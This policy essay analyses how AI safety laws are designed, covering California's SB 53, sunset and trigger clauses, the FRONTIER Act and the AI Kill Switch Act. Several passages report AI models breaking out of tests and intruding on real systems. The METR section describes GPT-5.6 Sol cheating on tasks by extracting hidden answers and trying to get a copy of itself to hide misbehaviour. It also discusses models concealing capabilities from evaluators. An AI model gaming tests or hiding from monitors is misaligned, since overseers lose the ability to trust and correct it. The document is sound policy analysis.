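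The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

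A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, though the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027.

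| State | Main duties | Penalty | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models, internal risks and incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | How a developer says it manages risk, what its assessments found, and which serious incidents it discovered |
| New York, from January 2027 | Framework, model reports, incident reports and registration | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Similar information, plus who owns the developer and whom to contact |
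| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Registration and incident reports, then a framework and yearly audit from January 2028 | Includes $1,000 a day for failing to register | Similar information, plus an auditor's opinion on whether the developer complied |

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four types require death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

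The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under the fourth type, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. The case for reporting Anthropic's three break-ins seems even weaker. So the state might not have learned of some of the year's most important warnings through its incident reports. A better definition would include serious near misses, such as a model breaking into a real organisation's computers, even if nobody was hurt.

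The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They bar a developer from punishing an employee for telling the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if the employee's job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but that may not help if they discover something dangerous but legal.

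Whistleblowers matter because the fines are small. Suppose a developer could avoid losing $20 million in business by hiding an incident, with a one in four chance of exposure. A $1 million fine adds only $250,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. If exposure would also cost the company $50 million in lost trust, the total expected cost is $12.75 million, still less than $20 million. But if protecting employees who speak up raises the chance of exposure to 60 per cent, the expected cost rises to $30.6 million, and reporting the incident becomes cheaper.

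Under SB 53, a developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one doesn't face them if it fails to comply.

### Disclosure as a substitute for control

One objection to requiring disclosure first is that a government may learn about a danger and be unable to act on it. In January 2024, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out this problem with President Biden's executive order. If the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it wasn't clear that the department had the power to intervene.

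SB 53 has much the same problem. The Office of Emergency Services can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law gives neither the office nor the attorney general the power to stop a release. A developer with a weak framework could accurately report a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply with the law.

Disclosure laws might also make legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. There is little sign of this so far, though the laws are recent. California's legislature said in its findings that further legislation might be needed if smaller companies' models became dangerous, and Illinois has since added audits. Members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models.

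Some supporters of disclosure have already decided that it isn't enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had supported transparency first. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block unsafe models, similar to how the United States regulates aircraft.

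Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to a summary of the company's proposals. This supports his view that the danger had become clearer. But it is weak evidence that disclosure laws work as intended, because it came from Anthropic's own model, not from anything officials had learned through California's reports.

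The best answer to the objection is probably to give an agency some power to act, which could be narrow, when it starts receiving reports. Anthropic suggests that an agency might have to ask a court to restrict a model, and could do so only for listed reasons, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but they would depend on the quality of the evaluation.

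### Freezing the format of today's practice

A disclosure law can also make developers keep producing a document after it has stopped being useful. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model because developers were already publishing "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks, at release. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. If developers use their most capable models internally for months before release, a report at release comes too late to warn anyone about that use.

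SB 53's regular summaries of internal risks partly solve this problem. The law also lets developers include the information it requires at release in a larger document. However, the state's yearly review covers the law's main definitions, not its list of topics.

Preferred disclosure formats are already changing. Less than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic proposed that developers publish a report at least every six months on the risks from all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier models they use internally. They would publish a separate system card only for a new model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. This is close to the regular reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

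A flexible format has a drawback too, because officials can't easily compare developers that describe their tests in different ways. California's legislature said it wanted "standardized" reporting, but it left much of the format to the companies. If every developer had to report how many novices completed the same laboratory task with its model, officials could compare the results. But they might keep using that task after it had stopped measuring the danger.

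A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring reports by statute and letting an agency set the format. New York's new office could set some of the format through its rulemaking power. The agency would need to remove old questions as well as add new ones. Otherwise, developers would spend more time on each report and officials would learn less from it.

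## Laws that expire, phase in or must be reviewed

Legislators who worry that a law will outlive its usefulness can set a date when the law ends, when part of it takes effect, or when someone must review how well it works. The most important detail is what happens if nobody has done anything by that date.

### Five ways to use a date

| Device | If nobody acts by the deadline | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
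| Sunset clause: a law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it | The law ends | Supporters, who must win another vote |
| Mandatory review: someone must assess the law by a set date | The law stays as it is | Critics, who must turn the findings into an amendment |
| Phased entry into force: duties begin in stages | The next duties begin | Opponents, who must pass a law to postpone them |
| Experimental law: a temporary rule covers some people or places, and officials compare them with the rest | The rule usually ends | Supporters, who must extend it to everyone |
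| Regulatory sandbox: a company tries out a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed | The ordinary rules apply again | The company, which must comply or get the rules changed |

Suppose a law makes AI developers hire an auditor every year. Three years later, 55 of 100 senators still support it, but any bill needs 60 votes. If the law has a sunset clause, the audits end because supporters don't have the votes to renew it. If it instead requires a review, the audits continue even if the review is critical, because opponents don't have the votes to repeal the law.

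Experimental laws are hard to use for frontier AI because there are few developers. Suppose a legislature picks five of ten large developers at random and audits them for three years. If each unaudited developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, that group will have an average of 1.5 incidents over the three years. If audits halve the risk, the audited group will average 0.75. But the unaudited group has a 21 per cent chance of having no incidents (0.9¹⁵), so the comparison would prove very little. Comparing states doesn't help much either, since California, New York and Illinois regulate mostly the same companies.

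The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox. A company that follows the supervisor's guidance there in good faith avoids fines under the Act but still has to pay for any damage it causes. This arrangement is reasonable for a tool that sorts hospital patients but riskier for a frontier model, since several models broke out of their developers' own tests in 2026.

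### What scholars have found

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first vote and should know more when they decide whether to renew. This is much the same idea as quasi-option value. A temporary law can also attract votes that a permanent one would not, since opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it. But its supporters have to assemble a majority again to renew it.

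Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) treats sunset clauses and experiments as ways for legislators to learn. They learn from an expiring law only if someone evaluates it before it ends. She also discusses legal objections, including that an experiment treats similar people differently. In later work on regulatory sandboxes, she criticises governments for designing them so loosely that nobody could generalise from the results.

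In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen searched American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes in which the government both committed to revisiting a rule and tried to produce the knowledge it would need to do so. They found only a handful.

Air quality rules are one of the better examples of mandatory review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. After the agency set its first limit on fine particles in 1997, the government funded more research, and an outside reanalysis largely confirmed the main health studies. But the agency didn't revise the limit until 2006, nine years later. The old limit stayed in force until then, which is the advantage of a review over a sunset clause, under which a rule expires if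 officials don't renew it in time.

California's SB 53 includes only two parts of this design, a yearly review and incident reports. It doesn't set up a research programme to find out whether safety frameworks reduce risk.

### A three-year law that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 restricted what states could do for three years, as some members of Congress have proposed for AI, so it is a useful test of whether temporary laws stay temporary. It barred states from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales, but states that already taxed access could continue.

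Congress also created a commission to study the subject before the three years were up. The commission reported in 2000, but its members couldn't reach the two-thirds majority they needed to make formal recommendations. The ban then had a long series of deadlines:

- In October 2001 it expired, and Congress renewed it about five weeks later.
- In November 2003 it expired again. Congress took 13 months to renew it, and did so retroactively.
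- In 2007 Congress extended it for seven years.
- In 2014 and 2015 Congress passed several short extensions, mostly in spending bills.
- In February 2016 Congress made it permanent as part of a trade law.

The deadlines led to some useful changes. In 2004, for example, Congress clarified that the ban covered broadband over telephone lines, which some states had been taxing as a telephone service. But nobody had to show that the ban was still necessary for a growing industry. Internet companies and their customers wanted it to continue, and the states, not Congress, lost the revenue.

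Other temporary laws do expire. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a temporary law is more likely to survive if an organised industry benefits from it. If so, a temporary ban on state AI laws may well last longer than a temporary safety duty.

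### The EU's timetable

The duties in the EU's AI Act were to begin in stages. In 2026, an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed part of that timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
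| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU had practical reasons to postpone the high-risk duties. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and some member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. If the duties had started anyway, companies would have had to guess what regulators expected.

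But the EU had mostly learned about its own readiness, rather than finding that uses of AI such as automated hiring were safer than it had thought. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies had also put political pressure on the EU by asking for a two-year pause. The postponement was therefore partly a retreat, though a limited one, since the EU kept the schedule for frontier developers and added new bans.

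The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, so those that had gambled on a delay were better off. This may make the new dates less credible. If companies expect another postponement, fewer will prepare, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for postponing again. Collingridge described a similar circle in how electricity planners hedged.

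Colorado changed its law even more. It passed a broad AI act in 2024 and later postponed the start to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, before the act had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. While companies use a long phase-in to prepare, opponents also have time to rewrite the law before anyone can see how it works.

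### Safety duties and preemption for three years

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that combined safety duties with preemption of state law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have needed audits twice a year. In return, states could not have kept or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use AI.

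The transparency duties, the audits and the preemption would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the sponsors hoped a shorter ban with safety duties attached would pass more easily, according to Broadband Breakfast.

This arrangement would have given both sides a reason to negotiate. If Congress did nothing, developers would no longer have had federal duties, but states could have regulated them again. Starting in 2028, a federal official would also have reported to Congress every year on incidents, outdated definitions and gaps in the government's powers. If the draft had become law in January 2027, Congress would have received at least two of these reports before deciding on renewal.

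However, the bargain was less balanced than the matching dates suggest:

- The preemption applied to state laws on developing *any* AI model, while the safety duties applied only to frontier developers.
- Each of the three parts had its own sunset clause. Nothing in the wording would have stopped Congress from renewing the preemption alone, perhaps in a spending bill, as it did with the ban on internet taxes.
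- The first audit could have come a year after enactment, so there would have been only about two years of audits to learn from.

The draft's whistleblower protection had no expiry date, but it covered reports of violations of federal law, so there would have been fewer violations to report once the transparency and audit duties expired.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would replace a floor for state AI laws with "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use it to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their worry was reasonable, because it isn't always clear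 whether a law regulates a model's development or its use. Even a failed lawsuit could have delayed a state law for much of the three years.

### What the FRONTIER Act kept

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. On July 23, they introduced the frontier safety rules as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which differs from the draft in several important ways.

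| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |
| Expiry of safety duties | After three years | None |
| Outside checks | Twice a year for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; a further assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
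| Emergency orders | None | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this bill |

The July bill would preempt fewer kinds of state law, but permanently. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption clause as aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. When the bill was introduced, Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Legislators who think they have only one chance to set policy have less reason to schedule another vote on it.

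The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also undergo an assessment of whether the framework was good enough. The state laws don't require such an assessment.

The bill replaced the sunset clauses with reviews. A new under secretary of commerce would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending every two years. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would make excessive regulation easier to correct than inadequate regulation. If a threshold covered too many harmless models, officials could raise it themselves, but they would have to ask Congress to cover a small reasoning model that turned out to be dangerous.

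The emergency orders do expire. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for at most 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary issued a new one. To restrict a model for a year, the secretary would have to issue a final order and renew it three times.

This is a sensible use of expiry dates. Blocking a safe model could do a lot of damage, and frequent renewals force officials to check whether the danger still exists. A single official can renew an order much faster than Congress can renew a statute. But a secretary under political pressure could let an order lapse, and the bill would then prevent any other federal official from restricting the model on the same grounds.

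The two sponsors' positions have since diverged. On November 19, Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so either sponsor would need to introduce a new bill.

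Trahan's change would serve much of the purpose of the June draft's sunset clause. If the federal law became outdated, states could add stronger duties at once instead of waiting for it to expire. However, someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. A state might require fewer audits than the federal government but make developers publish more of the results, and a court could reasonably call that law either stronger or weaker.

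### When an expiry date is worth the cost

Temporary laws make planning harder. Under the June draft, an audit firm would have had to hire experts and obtain a licence for a market that might exist for only two years, so some good firms might not have entered it. Developers who expected the requirements to expire might also have met them as cheaply as possible.

Each renewal also attracts lobbyists. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks let legislators keep raising money from the companies that want the breaks extended. Supporters of an AI safety law that expires would have to argue for it again at renewal, when the industry would be more entrenched.

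Laws can also lapse despite wide support. For example, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Congress revived it several weeks later, but only for a few months. The June draft included a section to renew it.

The worked example from the economic models can show when a sunset clause is worth these risks. In that example, a permanent law costs 20 − 8*r* on average, where *r* is the chance that legislators repeal it if it proves unnecessary. Now suppose the law expires after period one. Let *s* be the chance that legislators renew it if the risk is serious, and *w* the chance that they renew it even if the risk is harmless. The expected cost becomes

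10 + 0.2 × [10*s* + 100(1 − *s*)] + 0.8 × 10*w* = 30 − 18*s* + 8*w*.

The sunset clause is better only if *s* is greater than (10 + 8*r* + 8*w*)/18.

| Chance of repealing a needless permanent law (*r*) | Chance of renewing a needless temporary law (*w*) | A sunset clause is better if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, so it is never better |

A sunset clause is therefore most useful when legislators rarely repeal bad laws but reliably renew good ones. This combination is unusual because the deadlock that prevents repeal tends to prevent renewal too. If a serious risk would cost 1,000 in period two instead of 100, legislators in the middle row would have to be 98 per cent certain of renewing the law when it was needed.

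This is a good reason not to put an expiry date on safety duties meant to prevent a catastrophe. A mandatory review would let legislators learn how the law is working without ending it by accident. Preemption is different because if it lapses, states regain the power to act but don't have to use it. A Congress that wanted a temporary bargain could therefore let the preemption expire first and keep the safety duties until it voted to repeal them.

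## Laws that switch on or update when a condition is met

A trigger clause takes effect when a specified event happens, whereas a sunset clause takes effect on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. With a trigger clause, legislators can write the law early, while the technology is still easy to control, but delay its requirements until there is evidence of danger. This works only if someone can reliably tell when the event has happened.

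A drought rule shows the five parts of a trigger clause. Suppose a town bans garden hoses when its reservoir runs low.

- The condition is that the reservoir is less than 40 per cent full.
- The measurement is a gauge reading on the first of each month.
- The certifier is the official who reads the gauge and announces the result.
- The duty is to stop using hoses.
- The way back is a rule for ending the ban, for example when the reservoir is more than 60 per cent full. The gap between 40 and 60 keeps the ban from starting and stopping every few weeks.

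A trigger clause for frontier AI needs the same five parts, but no gauge shows how dangerous a model is.

### Developers' if-then commitments

AI developers used triggers before legislators did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have particular safeguards in place or delay the model.

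Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his main example, a model advises someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if that person would have, say, more than a 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. If the developer couldn't meet both conditions, it shouldn't deploy or even keep the model.

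People who disagree about when AI will gain the capability can still accept this promise. Those who expect it soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect little more than some testing.

Developers mostly use substitute tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards begin when tests show that a model is getting close. A buffer is useful even with better tests, because an expensive trial can still be inconclusive, as Hong and colleagues' biology trial was.

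*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different criticism. It lists commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed signs of deceiving its developers, and argues that AI has since met or nearly met every condition. Nobody has agreed on the right safeguards, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument relies on hindsight, because it is easy to choose conditions for 2020 after seeing what happened. But it is a good reason to write down the duty as well as the condition, since people can otherwise keep deciding that the latest evidence isn't quite enough.

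### What changes in a statute

Karnofsky expected companies to experiment first and thought regulators might be able to turn the proven commitments into rules about two years later, in late 2026. California now requires large developers to follow the thresholds in their own frameworks, but it hasn't chosen a tripwire for them. A statute that set one would change every part of a developer's commitment.

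| Part | In a developer's policy | In a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The company interprets its own words | A court may have to interpret them |
| Measurement | The company chooses the test and can replace it | The law or an agency says which tests count |
| Certifier | Managers, perhaps with outside advice | An official, or an evaluator whom an official supervises |
| Duty | The company can withdraw it | The company faces a penalty for a breach |
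| Way back | The company revises its policy | An official, a court or the legislature has to act |

Karnofsky would let an early voluntary commitment include an escape clause, so that a company could stop complying if a rival that hadn't made the commitment was close to building a more capable model. A statute reduces the need for such a clause because it also binds the company's domestic rivals. Karnofsky thinks voluntary commitments won't hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulation and probably international coordination will be necessary.

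However, a company has more reason to dispute a trigger set by law than one in its own policy, which it can withdraw. Its lawyers might argue about what counts as a "substantial chance" of success, or whether the testers gave the model too much help. The statute therefore has to be more precise than the policy it copies, although the science may not support that precision.

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best for risks where prevention is possible and important, as with a weapon. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for problems and respond.

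### The EU's presumption and its backups

The EU's AI Act already has a trigger clause for frontier AI. It applies when a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official online copy, as of July 27, 2026). The law presumes this if the model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattacks.

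The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the extra duties apply if it fails to substantiate that argument. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable measurement, because the computing total only determines who has to produce the evidence.

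When the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 provides this option only for designated models, so it is less clear how a developer whose model crossed the threshold could get it reclassified.

Compute thresholds go out of date, so under the Act the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads "shall" as a duty, but the Commission still has to judge when a change is necessary, and the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, two years after the Act became law. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission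 could also add thresholds. A threshold for the compute a model uses to answer might catch some of the reasoning models that the current one misses, but it would be harder to apply in advance.

Another trigger is the failure of voluntary cooperation. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission could impose common rules if developers and officials couldn't finish a code of practice by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies therefore had a reason to help write a workable code, since refusing might have left the Commission to write the rules alone.

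Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. After that, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list of powers under the Act, includes the Commission's power to adopt common specifications where standards are missing or insufficient.

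These backups make it less likely that one failed negotiation will leave a duty without detailed guidance. Their main weakness is that the Commission "may" impose common rules but doesn't have to. A Commission under pressure from industry could accept a weak code and never use the power.

### Reviews and borrowed standards

California's SB 53 has a weaker updating clause, since its yearly review only produces recommendations for the legislature to vote on. A legislature could avoid the vote by putting a formula in the statute, but the formula would rely on a forecast. Suppose researchers expect the computing needed for a given capability to halve every year, so the law halves its threshold of 10²⁶ operations every year. After three years, the threshold is 1.25 × 10²⁵. But if the true halving time is eight months, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start takes only about 4.4 × 10²⁴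 by then, so the threshold is almost three times too high.

A law can also borrow an outside standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, it could require developers to protect their model weights according to a published security standard. When US federal agencies do this, they adopt a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. The rule can therefore go out of date even after experts have updated the standard.

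If the law instead adopted each new edition automatically, it would stay current, but whoever wrote the standard could change the law. This would be risky if developers held most of the seats on the standards committee. As a compromise, each new edition could take effect after 90 days unless an official rejected it.

### Emergency powers after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has an incident as its condition. Any of four events would be enough:

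- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

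The secretary of homeland security would decide whether an incident had happened, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary could then order a proportionate response, from suspending some users to shutting the system down, and would have to check that the company had obeyed.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

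A supporter of the bill quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would require them to maintain that ability before anything goes wrong. This is probably its most useful provision, because without that ability a company couldn't comply with a shutdown order.

The emergency power would begin only after an incident. This isn't always too late, because a system concealing something or resisting a shutdown counts as an incident even if no one is hurt. But it would be hard to prove that a system had concealed an "intention", and almost any misbehaving agent could be said to pursue an unintended goal, so a lot would depend on the secretary's judgement.

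Oddly, the bill would also let the secretary extend the law to unreleased models but not remove the exclusion for incidents during structured testing. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, but the exclusion is in the definition of an incident, which only Congress could change.

The bill's least developed part is how an order ends. It sets no end date and doesn't specify what a company must show to have an order lifted. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would lapse unless the commerce secretary renewed them, which seems better. The fine for defying an order, up to $20 million a day, may also be too small for the largest companies. A company that earned $10 billion a year from the system would take in about $27 million a day. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the company.

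Representative Lieu plans to push for the bill in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Most triggers depend on danger, but *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes one that depends on the cost of compliance. The two legal scholars, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of complying with AI laws, such as running tests, watching for incidents and writing reports. A duty could therefore begin once AI had made it cheap to follow, a condition they call an "automatability trigger".

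In O'Keefe and Frazier's example, a law would penalise anyone who exported certain model weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and could either make an untrained person 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to be available to every company for no more than $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each. All these figures are placeholders.

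The trigger would protect small companies better than a revenue threshold does, because it would limit the cost for every company the law covers. It would also give companies a reason to build the tests, since a law would create customers for those tests. But some expenses and delays would remain, because AI can't guard a building, replace people where a law requires human testers, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

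O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the duty could begin too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before compliance becomes cheap. The accuracy requirement makes this more likely. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, the secretary would need to see it identify about 300 of them in a row, and there may never be that many to try it on. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could misuse the test as a guide for training a model to engineer pathogens.

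Legislators could reduce the delay by adding a backstop date, so that the duty would begin when the test was ready or on January 1, 2029, whichever came first. Developers would otherwise benefit if nobody built the test, and the date would give them a reason to build it quickly.

### A duty that begins at 24 hours

How a condition is measured can matter more than the condition itself. Suppose a law requires a developer to hire outside evaluators and strengthen its security once a model has a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. This threshold is less precise than it seems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results.

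The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Would the duty begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
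| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

How testers score cheating can determine whether a model falls above or below the 50 per cent line. Suppose a model tries ten day-long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 67 per cent if they discard those attempts, and 80 per cent if they count cheating as success.

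A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring programming skill. But a law about dangerous models might treat the ability to get around restrictions as part of the danger, and under the standard method a model could stay below the legal threshold because it cheated.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It designed its tasks to take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a 24-hour threshold is at the edge of what the tasks can test. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A statute would therefore have to specify the tasks, the prompts and the scoring, as well as the number of hours.

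METR used the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. This judgment was probably more reliable than any of the three figures, but a company could more easily challenge it in court as a matter of opinion.

METR also wasn't independent enough to act as a legal certifier. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

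### How a trigger can fail

A developer that wants to avoid a duty could keep its test results low in many ways, such as giving the testers a weaker version of the model, choosing unhelpful prompts or stopping training just below the threshold. Any test that determines whether a company has to spend money has this problem, but it is worse when the company also runs the test.

A model could also prevent the duty from taking effect by recognising the test and hiding the ability that would trigger it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

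METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release can't settle whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Legislators should therefore be careful about letting a company escape a duty because its latest model passed a test.

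A trigger can also work as designed and still come too late. Suppose an agency starts writing detailed rules when a model reaches a 24-hour time horizon and needs a year to finish. If time horizons double every four months, the best models will have reached 192 hours by the time the rules take effect. To have rules ready at 24 hours, the agency would have to start when models reach 3 hours. If horizons double every seven months, it could start at about 7 hours.

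Legislators can avoid most of this delay by having the agency write the rules in advance and using the trigger only to bring them into force. Some of that work might be wasted if the danger never arrives, or need redoing if it takes an unexpected form, but drafting a rule costs much less than making every developer follow it.

### American limits on delegation

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so courts limit how much of it Congress can hand to officials. Trigger clauses have long been allowed within those limits. In 1810 Congress provided that if the president proclaimed that either Britain or France had stopped violating America's neutral trade, trade restrictions would revive against the other. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813).

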